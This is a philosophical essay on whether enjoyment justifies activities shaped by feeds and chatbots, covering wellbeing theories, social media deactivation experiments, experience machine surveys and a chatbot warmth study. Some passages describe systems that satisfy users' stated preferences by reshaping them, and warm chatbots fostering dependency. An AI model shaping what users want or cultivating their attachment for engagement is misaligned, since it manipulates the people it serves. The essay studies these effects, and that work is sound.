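# Whether enjoying an activity makes it right when a designed system has shaped it

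## The claim to be tested and its terms

People often defend activities as different as playing chess and eating cream cakes by saying that those who do them enjoy them, chose them, and approve of them when asked. This defence rests on an idea about *wellbeing*, the philosophers' word for how well a life goes for the person living it. The defence is harder to assess when a designed system, such as a video feed, game, advertisement or chatbot, supplies the activity and also helps form the tastes by which its users judge it.

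An invented case fixes the details. Nadia, an adult, has two free hours each evening. She used to spend one of them reading, which she enjoyed at 6 out of 10, and the other with friends, which she enjoyed at 9. A video app that has learned her tastes now fills both hours at 7 out of 10, and she says she is glad of the change. A defender of her evenings might argue like this:

1. Nadia enjoys her evenings with the app and approves of them.
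2. So the evenings are good for her.
3. So spending them this way is the right thing for her to do.
4. So the designer of the app was right to encourage it.

The argument starts with a report about Nadia's state of mind and ends with a verdict on somebody else's conduct. Each line after the first needs more support than the line before it provides, but in conversation people tend to compress all four into one remark ("she likes it, so what's the problem?").

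### What each step needs

The claim that Nadia enjoys and approves of her evenings is factual, but the app's records can't establish it. They hold *engagement*, meaning clicks, viewing time and return visits. In *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on feeds and authenticity, Brown (2026) imagines a user who skips one video and stays on the next for twelve seconds. He lists six descriptions of the user that fit this same record. For example, the user may have enjoyed the video and wanted more like it, thought it a waste of time that happened to catch the eye, watched because they hated it, or not been watching at all because a spouse had started talking.

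Companies nonetheless treat heavy use as evidence of value. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified in February 2026 in a Los Angeles trial over whether social media platforms addict and harm children. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) reported his argument that Instagram is valuable and that this is why "people will want to use it more". The opposing lawyer asked whether people also tend to use something more if it is addictive. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg replied, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). Heavy use is consistent with both value and addiction. Nadia's case is a story, so we can take her enjoyment and approval as given, which we can never do in a real case.

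Getting from there to "good for her" requires an account of what makes a life go well. It also requires a comparison, since an evening can be good and still worse than the one it replaced, and gladness is a poor guide to which was better. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. He knows what both would be like, stays home, and never regrets it. Had he gone to the party, he would never have regretted that either. If lack of regret proved that the chosen evening was better, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. Parfit instead counts the preferences he would have had under each alternative and compares their strength. If he would be mildly glad of the party and very glad of the play, the play gives him the better evening. So someone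 can be glad of her life from beginning to end although another life would have been better for her. We can't tell from Nadia's gladness about the app how glad she would have been without it.

Suppose the evenings are good for Nadia. That doesn't settle whether they are right, because value for a person is different from moral value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a donation to charity, which may be morally good while it remains an open question whether it is good for the giver. Conversely, if Nadia had promised one of her hours to a friend recovering from surgery, the videos could be good for her and breaking the promise still wrong. In a weaker sense, "the right thing for her to do" means only the sensible choice given her own interests. The defender then has less to prove, but must still show that nothing better was open to her.

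The last line changes the subject from Nadia to the designer, who has different knowledge, motives and means. If a matchmaker lies about a suitor's debts, the marriage may be happy and the couple may be right to stay in it, but the lie was still wrong. The designer's conduct may also be defensible even if the evenings do Nadia little good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can consistently hold a very demanding view of what is good for people and a strict rule against interfering with them. Such a person could think Nadia's evenings poor and still think the designer free to offer them. So if a step in the argument fails, its conclusion is unproved, but a defender may still be able to support it with a different argument.

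### Enjoyment, preference, endorsement

*Enjoyment* here means pleasure taken in an activity while doing it. Nadia's 7 out of 10 measures her enjoyment. When she says she is glad of the change, she is making a judgement about the evenings, which she could make or withhold whether or not she enjoyed them.

To have a *preference* is to want one thing more than another, and "wanting" has two senses that matter here. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, distinguishes finding something truly appealing from wanting it in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it. When Nadia picks up her phone at eight o'clock, she shows that disposition, but this doesn't establish whether the evening ahead appeals to her.

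*Reflective endorsement* is approval of one's own wants or way of life after thinking about them. The idea owes much to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished first-order desires for things from second-order desires about which desires to have. Brown illustrates the difference with a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to keep working as one, but she doesn't endorse that want and would like to be a painter. Nadia's "I'm glad" is an endorsement only if she has given the matter some thought. Tapping a smiling face in a pop-up survey would not qualify. People disagree about how much thought is enough, and under what conditions.

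### Shaping and offering

A system *shapes* a person when it changes what they do, want or approve of, compared with what would have happened without it. Read loosely, this would cover every new shop and library, since a new option can change what people do just by being available. The comparison should therefore keep the options the same and remove only the steering. For Nadia, that would mean a plain catalogue of the same videos, with nothing to rank them for her, start the next one or call her back. If she would still spend both hours watching and still be glad, the app has only given her an option. If she would watch for twenty minutes and then phone a friend, the app has shaped her evening. It has also shaped her if she would behave the same either way but its steering has led her to think less of reading.

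The line blurs in practice because every option has to be presented somehow. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a theoretical paper on how AI systems affect human preferences, accounts for this. In its model, what a person wants next depends on what she wants now, her beliefs and circumstances, what the system does (such as which video it picks), and how the system presents it. The model treats the last two separately because a learned policy controls what the system does and designers control how it is presented, but both can shape what she wants.

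The Los Angeles jury had to make a similar separation for legal reasons. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains that jurors were told to ignore the content of the posts and videos, because American law shields platforms from responsibility for what others post. The plaintiff's lawyers pointed to endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The jury found Meta and YouTube liable, and in June 2026 a judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. The plaintiff had started on YouTube at six and on Instagram at nine, so we can infer little from the verdict about an adult like Nadia. Still, the jurors managed to consider the platforms' design separately from the content.

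Shaping people is not wrong in itself. Teachers shape their pupils, and Brown observes that people have always built their lives partly out of other people's recommendations. Kanwal and Tran hold that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable. If a particular case of shaping is wrong, some further fact about it must make it wrong.

### Harm and wronging

An event or action *harms* a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred. This is the standard formulation, as given by Carlson (2018). Accounts of this kind are dominant, according to *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), a London School of Economics notice about a paper in which Adam Wingårdh attacks them.

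The comparison is with what would have happened otherwise, which may differ from what happened before. If Nadia would have kept reading and seeing her friends, her evenings on the app should be compared with those evenings. If her friends all moved abroad in the month she installed it, her old evenings are the wrong comparison, and she may have been worse off without the app. The definition has a known problem with omissions. A neighbour who doesn't buy Nadia a piano leaves her worse off than if he had bought it, yet hardly anyone would say that he harmed her. The same problem arises when a designer could have built a better app but didn't.

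To *wrong* someone is to treat her in a way she has a claim against. Jonker's *In Defense of Directed Duties* gives the example of a promise to help Stephanie move house. Breaking the promise is wrong, and it also wrongs Stephanie in particular, because the help was owed to her. Wronging someone is different from harming her. A rival who beats Nadia fairly to a job leaves her worse off without wronging her, while a stranger who reads her diary and tells no one wrongs her even if her life goes on exactly as before. So if the designer proved that the evenings were good, that would answer a complaint of harm but might not answer a complaint about deception.

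### Three families of accounts

Parfit sorted accounts of wellbeing into three kinds, and most philosophers since have kept his division.

*Hedonism* is the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern advocate, measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity. Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is. Some think it is a distinctive feeling. Others think that enjoyable experiences, such as eating a hamburger and playing water polo, have too little in common for that, and they count as pleasant any experience that the person wants to continue while having it. On either view, a hedonist will judge Nadia's evenings by how she experiences them.

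On a *preference-satisfaction account*, or desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. In the simplest version, as Heathwood states it, satisfying a stronger desire benefits her more, and she needn't feel satisfied or even know that she got what she wanted. If Nadia wants her friends to think well of her, her life goes better on this account if they do, whatever she believes. Economists adopted the view partly because pleasure is hard to measure, whereas choices seemed to reveal what people prefer.

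On an *objective-list account*, some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, developing one's abilities and awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being deceived and being manipulated, which are directly relevant to how an app gets people to spend time on it. Pleasure may also be on the list. On this account, Nadia's reading and friendships could be good for her even if she never misses them.

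The families often agree about what is good but disagree about why. A desire theorist thinks deception is bad for Nadia because she doesn't want to be deceived, while an objective-list theorist thinks its badness explains why she doesn't want it. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls this division into families standard but argues for a more expansive one. *Positive Alignment (2026)*, a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, adds perfectionism, the view that wellbeing lies in exercising human capacities well. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats perfectionism as one form of objective-list account.

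### The judge in the case

Nadia's app learns from what she does. According to Brown, a feed like hers removes items that break the platform's rules, narrows the remaining millions to about 500 that might interest her, scores each by how engaging she will probably find it, and reorders the result for variety. The score is based mainly on how she and people who behaved like her responded to similar items. In a simplified scoring rule that Brown quotes, a predicted share counts ten times as much as a predicted like, expected viewing time adds points, and probable clickbait loses points. The rule has no term for whether she would enjoy an item or approve of having watched it.

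What the app shows Nadia tonight can affect what she wants tomorrow, and the app then learns from what she clicks. Kanwal and Tran see that this is a problem for any test that checks only whether a system satisfies the preferences people express. A system could pass such a test either by respecting those people or by changing what they want.

Suppose that a year ago Nadia would have called two hours of video a wasted evening. Perhaps she was a snob about video, and the app gave her good reasons to change her mind by showing her films about glassblowing and deep-sea biology. Or perhaps months of short clips made books feel slow, and she adjusted her opinions to fit her habits. In both cases she reports 7 out of 10 and says she is glad. Asking her again, more earnestly, wouldn't settle which happened, because she would answer using the same judgment that is in question. Her earlier view isn't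 neutral either, since she had never tried the app and something had shaped her love of reading too.

Influence can even make someone a better judge. Brown discusses Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending things that suggested it. He cautions that users can't see why a feed picked an item and may draw a false conclusion about themselves from it.

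Accounts of wellbeing depend on Nadia's verdict to different degrees. If the app taught her to enjoy short videos, the pleasure is real and a hedonist will count it towards her wellbeing. Under a simple desire theory, satisfying her new desire counts too. An objective list theory doesn't require her approval, but people still have to decide what belongs on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that all three kinds of theory can rest only on reflective judgement. The people making those judgements also have feeds on their phones, which may have shaped what they value.

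## Is enjoyment enough for a good life?

Hedonism is the account of wellbeing that best supports Nadia's defender. On this view, only pleasure is good for her in itself, and everything else is good for her only as a means to it, so her defender doesn't need to show that short videos deserve her enjoyment. Bentham accepted this consequence. He wrote that, prejudice apart, the simple game of push-pin is worth as much as music and poetry, and is worth more if it gives more pleasure.

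There are serious arguments for this view. Pleasure and pain matter to whoever feels them, and it would be odd to ask someone in agony why she minds. Most other things that seem good for people, such as friendship, health and knowledge, also tend to bring pleasure. When one of them brings none, as with a memorised phone number that is never used, it's hard to say what good it does. A hedonist isn't troubled that the app trained Nadia's tastes, since every chess player also had to be taught to enjoy chess.

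### What the evening replaced

Yet a hedonist can object to Nadia's evenings without finding an unpleasant minute in them. Since the total over her whole life is what counts, each hour with the app has to beat the hour it replaced. Nadia's ratings give these totals:

- Before the app: 6 (reading) + 9 (friends) = 15
- With the app: 7 + 7 = 14

Both evenings are pleasant, but the second is worse by a point. Over a year of such evenings, Nadia loses 365 points without having a single bad night. This is harm by *displacement*, meaning that the app makes her worse off only because it replaces something better. Such harm is easy to miss because she has nothing to complain about while it happens.

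The loss comes entirely from the hour Nadia used to spend with her friends. She enjoys the app one point more than reading but two points less than seeing her friends. If she watched videos during her old reading hour and still saw her friends, she would get 7 + 9 = 16, the best total of the three. So a hedonist doesn't object to the app itself, and would tell Nadia to give up reading before she gives up seeing her friends.

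The defender can dispute the numbers, because friends sometimes cancel. Since 6 + 8 = 14, the old evenings come out ahead only while the hour set aside for friends averages more than 8. Suppose Nadia's enjoyment of that hour drops to 4 whenever a friend cancels. Then one cancellation in five brings the average down to exactly 8, and with any more than that the app is the better choice. On the other hand, friends who hear "not tonight" for a month stop asking, so Nadia may lose later evenings with them too if she chooses the app. Adding the ratings also assumes that the step from 8 to 9 is as big as the step from 6 to 7, which a rating out of ten doesn't guarantee.

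### Paying people to leave

We can't observe Nadia's evening both with and without the service, but researchers can take a service away from a random group of people and compare them with others who keep it. In the best-known early attempt, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) recruited 2,897 Facebook users through advertisements and paid a random group of them to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who left spent less time online and more time with family and friends and watching television alone. They reported higher wellbeing. They also knew less about the news, held less polarised political views, and used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

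Two of the same economists then led a study about twenty times as large. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two parallel experiments run before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. All were American adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27 percent of each sample $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because both groups were offered money to leave, the experiments compared six weeks away with one.

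Before and after the experiment, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time". The researchers combined the three answers into an index. Some people in the six-week groups went back early. On a typical day, 15 to 20 percent of people in those groups used the platform, compared with about 90 percent in the comparison groups. The researchers corrected for this to estimate the effect on people who stay off completely because of the payment.

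Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread), and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. These effects are small and would move someone at the 50th percentile to the 52.4th for Facebook and the 51.6th for Instagram. Psychological interventions, including cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness, improve wellbeing by 0.27 on average, so leaving Facebook did about 22 percent as much and leaving Instagram about 15 percent. The Instagram result missed the researchers' own threshold for statistical significance after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. Seven earlier, smaller experiments, including the 2020 one, had found an average improvement of 0.11.

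Measuring displacement requires knowing what people did with the freed time, and the new study tracked this better than the old one. In 2020 the researchers relied on participants' own accounts of how they spent their time. In the later study, more than a quarter of the Facebook sample and about a quarter of the Instagram sample let software record their phone use. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. The other 28 minutes went to apps such as Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and web browsers. People who left Instagram gained 20 minutes a day and, as far as the researchers could detect, spent all of it on other apps.

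The experiments mostly compared one app with other apps. They don't show how an hour on Facebook compares with an hour among friends, because few participants made that swap. Nadia might not make it either. If she lost her video app, she might well open a different one, and her friends would still be at home with theirs. A service that reaches everybody at once could change how people spend their evenings in ways that experiments paying individuals to leave would not detect. Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 provides some evidence. Allcott and colleagues cite a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, who found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations as campuses gained access. But Facebook had no news feed then, so it is only loosely comparable to today's service.

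An average can also hide large differences between people. An average of 0.060 could mean that almost everyone gains a little by leaving a platform, or that some people gain a lot and others lose. Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 among women aged 18 to 24, while the effects in other groups were less than half as large and might have been zero. Leaving Facebook seemed to help people over 35 most. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so they are suggestive at best.

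The study has further limits. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people invited completed it, and those who did were willing to leave for $25 a week, so it excluded the users most attached to the platforms. It covered five extra weeks before a tense election. Participants knew what the experiment was about when they described their moods. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, though under their agreement the independent academics controlled the analysis and the text, and Meta couldn't block publication. Deactivation also removes the whole service, including friends' posts and the ranking that picks among them, so the results don't isolate what this report calls shaping.

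Even so, randomised evidence is far better than the earlier evidence. When Allcott and colleagues analysed their own data with the usual non-experimental methods, comparing heavier users with lighter ones or following the same people over time, the estimates were off in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. The experiments support a modest form of the hedonist's warning. People can use a service every day, want payment to give it up, and still feel slightly better on average without it. The results don't justify telling Nadia that she is one of those people.

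### The experience machine

Suppose next year's version of the app is so good that Nadia's enjoyment rates 10 in each of the two hours. Her total rises to 20, and a hedonist must now judge the app better for her than her books and her friends. Anyone who still thinks she has lost something must think that enjoyment isn't the only thing that is good for her.

The philosopher Robert Nozick tested this idea with an extreme case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. Neuropsychologists would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes on your head. You could choose your experiences two years at a time, and inside the tank you would believe they were really happening. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay and look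 after them. If only experience matters, you should plug in, but Nozick expected his readers to refuse.

Nozick gave three reasons for refusing the machine. People want to do certain things, such as write a novel, and not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone who had floated in a tank for years was brave, kind or witty. Finally, the machine would confine them to a man-made reality, no deeper than what people can construct.

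Nadia's app is far from such a machine. She knows she is watching videos, and a film about deep-sea biology may teach her true things about the deep sea. Nozick's first reason still applies to her, because watching someone blow glass isn't blowing glass. The machine matters to her case mainly as a test of hedonism. If it refutes hedonism, the defender can't infer from "she enjoys it" that "it's good for her overall", even when the total favours the app.

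Weijers and Nicholls (2018) break the argument into premises and reject the two that surveys can help to test. One is that most reasonable people, told to ignore their responsibilities to others, would choose reality over the machine. The other is that the best explanation for their choice is that reality matters to them in itself.

Their doubts go back to an experiment that the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published in 2010. He suspected *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. Nozick's readers believe they live in reality, so refusing the machine also means keeping the life they have. De Brigard instead asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in a machine and could now unplug. Rowland (2017) reports in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that 87 percent preferred to stay when life outside meant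 being a prisoner in a maximum-security jail, and 50 percent when it meant being a millionaire in Monaco.

If people cared strongly about reality, we would expect more of them to leave for Monaco. But the result is awkward for hedonism too. A millionaire's life in Monaco is presumably pleasant, so love of pleasure and love of reality both favour unplugging, yet half the students stayed. They may have been showing status quo bias. As Weijers (2018) suggests in *Experience Machine Experiments*, they may also have been thinking of the people they would leave behind. Each version had only 24 students. Rowland points out that reversing the story doesn't remove the bias, because the machine is now the familiar option and the bias favours it.

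*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014) uses a version of the story in which neither option is the status quo. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, switching without noticing, and that nearly all his best times were in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and will forget having chosen. Of 82 people, 54.5 percent said the machine was the best choice for Boris. When Weijers gave Nozick's original story to 79 people, only 16 percent were willing to connect to the machine.

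By Weijers's estimate, status quo bias explains less than a third of that difference. He tested intermediate versions and attributed 12 of the roughly 40 percentage points to neutralising the status quo, another 12 to asking about a stranger instead of oneself, and the remaining 16 to removing other distractions in Nozick's story.

Boris's machine life was also much more fun than his real one. Someone could think that reality is good for him in itself but still think that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that both lives were equally long and happy. Of 81 people, 73 said that Boris should choose the real life. Of the other eight, seven gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or had assumed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. A strict hedonist should say that the choice makes no difference. The form had no box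 for that answer, but participants had to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

This is the best evidence against strict hedonism in the series, but it comes from a tie-breaking question, where even a faint preference for reality will settle the choice between two equally pleasant lives. The 90 percent majority suggests that most people value reality, but it doesn't show how much. Weijers's result, with more pleasure available in the machine, suggests that many of them value reality less than a large gain in enjoyment.

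Many people seem to value their real friends and family above a more enjoyable life. In his 2018 surveys, Weijers offered 140 people a machine that was "vastly more enjoyable" than ordinary life and supplied improved versions of their favourite people. Asked what would be best for themselves, leaving aside the effects on others, 42 percent said they should accept. He then told a second group, of 101 people, that their family and friends had all gone into their own machines, and acceptance rose to 68 percent. Weijers thinks the first figure counts against opponents of hedonism, since Nozick had expected almost everyone to refuse. But 58 percent still turned down a far more enjoyable life. Since the machine supplied simulated friends in both surveys, the rise in acceptance suggests that many of those who refused in the first wanted to stay with their real ones.

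Hedonists can reply that Rowland's 73 were reporting a useful habit, and no survey can rule this out. Deception usually leads to pain in the end, so people may have learned to recoil from it, and may go on recoiling when a story stipulates that no pain will follow. But habit and evolution also taught people to value pleasure, so a hedonist who dismisses one conviction because of its origins needs a reason to keep the other. Some philosophers object to the surveys because they think the trained judgement of philosophers should carry more weight than the answers of people new to the question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses this expertise objection.

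De Brigard (2025) maintains his position in *Reality Doesn't Matter*. He adds aversion to risk as another explanation for refusing the machine, and points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. But Second Life users are also meeting other people. Two friends who meet there regularly through avatars have a real friendship, and nothing in Nozick's argument counts against it. Companion chatbots are a harder case, since people disagree about whether there is anyone there to befriend.

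Nozick's argument is weaker than its reputation suggests. The share of people who refuse the experience machine is not a clean measure of how much people value reality, and in later surveys many people would give up reality for enough enjoyment. The argument still supports the claim that two equally pleasant lives can differ in how good they are for the people living them. That claim, if sound, is enough to refute hedonism, but it leaves enjoyment as a large part of a good life.

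### Enjoying what is worth enjoying

An objective-list theorist can say that the machine leaves out real friendship, knowledge and achievement. By the same list, Nadia may be worse off because she lost her friends, even if the improved app gives her 20 points of pleasure.

List theories are harder to apply when one item on the list improves and another gets worse. The people who left Facebook in 2018 saw more of their family and friends and knew less about the news. A hedonist would turn both changes into pleasure and pain and add them up. A list theorist has a gain in friendship and a loss in knowledge, with no agreed way to weigh one against the other. Most list theorists accept this, since they think that comparing lives takes judgement and that a tidy formula would obscure the difficulty.

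A deeper objection is that a list can leave out the person's own attitude to the things on it. If a man plays the violin superbly but hates every minute of it, his achievement is real, yet it's hard to believe that his life is going well because of it. At the end of his appendix on these theories, Parfit suggested that hedonists and list theorists might each be half right. Perhaps knowledge, love and the awareness of beauty do little for someone who doesn't want them, and pleasure in worthless things also does little. The philosopher Robert Adams described a related idea as "enjoyment of the excellent". On these *hybrid* accounts, enjoyment makes a life better when its object is worth enjoying.

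A toy formula shows how this changes the verdict on Nadia. Multiply her enjoyment of each hour by the worth of what she is enjoying, from 0 for worthless to 1 for fully worthwhile:

value of an hour = enjoyment × worth

The unhappy violinist gets 0 × 1 = 0. If reading and friendship both score 1 for worth, Nadia's old evenings keep their total of 15. If her videos score 0.5, her evenings with the app fall to 3.5 + 3.5 = 7. Even replacing books with videos, as a hedonist recommended, now looks doubtful. An hour of video at 7 beats an hour of reading at 6 only if 7 × worth is greater than 6, so the videos must score above about 0.86. The films about glassblowing might score that high, but clips of people falling off trampolines probably wouldn't.

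Taken strictly, the formula is too harsh. If the trampoline clips score 0, a hospital patient who laughs at them for an hour gets no benefit, which is hard to accept. A more plausible hybrid gives some value to every harmless pleasure and more to pleasure in worthwhile things. The defender of Nadia's evenings can accept that version, but she then has to discuss what is in the videos and what Nadia gets from them, because a rating of 7 is no longer enough to support her case.

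Critics ask who decides what goes on the list. Philosophers, for example, have tended to include philosophy. Eighteenth-century moralists worried about young women reading novels much as people now worry about phones, and some would have left Nadia's books off the list. If the list only records what educated people of one period admire, it has no authority over someone who prefers trampolines.

One reply is that nobody writes the list of worthwhile things, just as nobody decides what is poisonous. People can be wrong about what belongs on it, as the moralists were about novels. We can say so because we can point to what novels do for their readers, and a defender of short videos can make the same sort of case. The analogy is imperfect because a chemist can test for arsenic, but nobody has an equivalent test for worth. The closest is a comparison like Rowland's, in which judges consider two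 equally enjoyable lives and say whether one still seems better. That method can be used on friendship or knowledge as well as on reality, but the judges' upbringing may have determined their answers.

Another reply is that a hedonist critic also has a list, with pleasure as its only item, and she has to defend that item by the same kind of reflection. Having a longer list doesn't mean ranking hobbies, because "friendship" and "achievement" are broad headings that people can fill with chess, five-a-side football or an online game they play with cousins abroad.

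John Stuart Mill, a hedonist who thought some pleasures were higher than others, proposed to let experienced people judge between them. If nearly everyone who knows two pleasures well prefers one of them, that one is more valuable. Nadia seems to qualify as a judge, since she has spent many evenings with books and many with the app, and she is glad of the change. But Mill also warned that the capacity for nobler feelings is a tender plant that dies easily for lack of nourishment. He thought people may lose the ability to enjoy a higher pleasure and then take up a lower one because it's all they can still enjoy. To use Nadia as a judge, we would have to know whether she could still become absorbed in a novel.

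The question of who writes the list matters most when a company writes it. Suppose the makers of Nadia's app decided to rank glassblowing above trampolines because they thought glassblowing was better for her. Particular people would then be writing a list, probably without her knowledge, and applying it to her evenings. She could object to that even if she agreed that glassblowing was better for her.

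## Wanting an activity more while liking it less

Psychologists call the pleasure an experience gives *liking* and the drive to seek or continue it *wanting*. The two usually rise and fall together, so Nadia's return to the app each evening seems like decent evidence that she enjoys it. But people can also feel driven to repeat something that gives them little pleasure, and in those cases returning is evidence only of wanting.

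### How liking and wanting come apart

In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food and drugs. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments that changed this view. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can judge from a rat's face whether it likes a taste. When researchers destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions, the rats stopped eating, drinking or pursuing any other reward. Yet they still licked their lips as usual when someone put a sweet solution into their mouths. When researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food more keenly but showed no sign of liking it more.

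Something similar happens in people. In one study that Robinson and Berridge discuss, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too low to feel or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often, and many insisted that they had been trying the two equally. A video platform's records could likewise show a clear favourite among videos that viewers consider worthless.

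Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction explains how repeated exposure can widen the gap between wanting and liking. In vulnerable people, taking a drug repeatedly makes the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it, which they call *sensitisation*. Reminders of the drug then set off stronger bursts of wanting, while the pleasure of taking it stays the same or declines. Sensitisation can last for months or years after someone stops, which would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal is over, even when they don't expect to enjoy the drug much.

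The evidence for the theory comes mainly from drugs, and Robinson and Berridge think most drug users may never become sensitised. They say sensitisation only potentially plays a role in behavioural addictions such as gambling. The theory may therefore not apply to apps, even though a phone notification is also a reminder. An app could still separate liking from wanting in some other way. To test whether one does, researchers would have to measure both in the same people over many sessions.

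### A month with a friendly chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with chatbots in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They wanted to vary how "relationship-seeking" an AI was, meaning how much it behaved as if trying to befriend its user. Such behaviour included joking, simulating emotion, claiming to have lived through things, disclosing more about itself over time and showing a personal interest in the user.

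The researchers controlled the AI's warmth with a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it processes a conversation. They chose this over written instructions because a user can often override such instructions by asking the chatbot to behave differently. They trained the vector on pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding, and applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model. To vary the warmth, they multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, with higher numbers making the AI warmer and negative numbers making it colder. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that each step up made the AI seem warmer without making it noticeably less coherent.

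For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population by age, gender and race. They randomly assigned each person to one setting for four weeks, with a five- to ten-minute conversation every weekday. They also randomised whether people discussed their own emotional lives or UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session with the AI and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

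After each conversation, participants rated the AI from 0 (boring) to 100 (engaging). In the first session, they rated the warm versions (the two positive settings) 11 points higher than the cold versions (the two negative ones). By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm AI fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points in total, while ratings of the cold AI rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 in total. So about half of the narrowing came from people tiring of the warm AI, and the other half from people getting used to the cold one. Participants rated the two about equally helpful throughout.

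Wanting, however, increased. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues call this *separation distress*. It averaged 6 points higher with the warm AI than with the cold one. It rose by about 2 points a week across all the settings, and it rose faster with warmer AIs. By the end, people who had talked to a warm AI also scored about 6 points higher, out of 100, on their inclination to seek AI companionship in future. In the single-session group, warmth had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later.

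Growing attachment and fading excitement can be healthy, as in many marriages. Kirk and colleagues respond that people in a good relationship come to feel better understood. Their participants felt less connected to the AI and less understood by it as the weeks passed, and the decline was steeper with warmer versions.

At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to their AI. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took time they weren't paid for. Forty-four percent did it. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, though the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two studies at random. Overall, goodbyes were no more common with the warm AI than with the cold, partly because people also often said goodbye to the coldest version, which some may have done just to be polite.

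The researchers also sorted individuals by whether their liking and their separation distress had risen or fallen:

| | Distress rose | Distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers interpreted falling liking and rising distress, which they found in 23 percent of people, as signs of dependency. This is a loose use of the word, because they sorted people only by the direction of each trend. Someone whose liking slipped slightly could be put in the same category as someone who was bored and miserable. The 23 percent also includes people who spent the month discussing policy with a cold AI. The difference between the groups is a better guide to the effect of warmth. There was about one additional person in this category for every 23 who got a warm AI instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when a warm AI discussing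 emotions was compared with a cold AI discussing policy.

Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth. Engagingness, separation distress and interest in future companionship all peaked around the 0.5 setting and were lower at 1. Excessive friendliness seems to put people off. When the researchers scored 100 existing models on the same scale, the median model released in 2025 was at 0.28, closer to the setting that produced the most attachment than to the coldest or warmest. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of brief conversations, and in this trial warmth looked best in brief conversations.

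### Did the conversations do any good?

Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The warm AI had no discernible effect on either score compared with the cold one. The estimated effects were 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health, and the second could easily be due to chance. People felt a little better right after talking to the warm AI, but this improvement shrank over the month.

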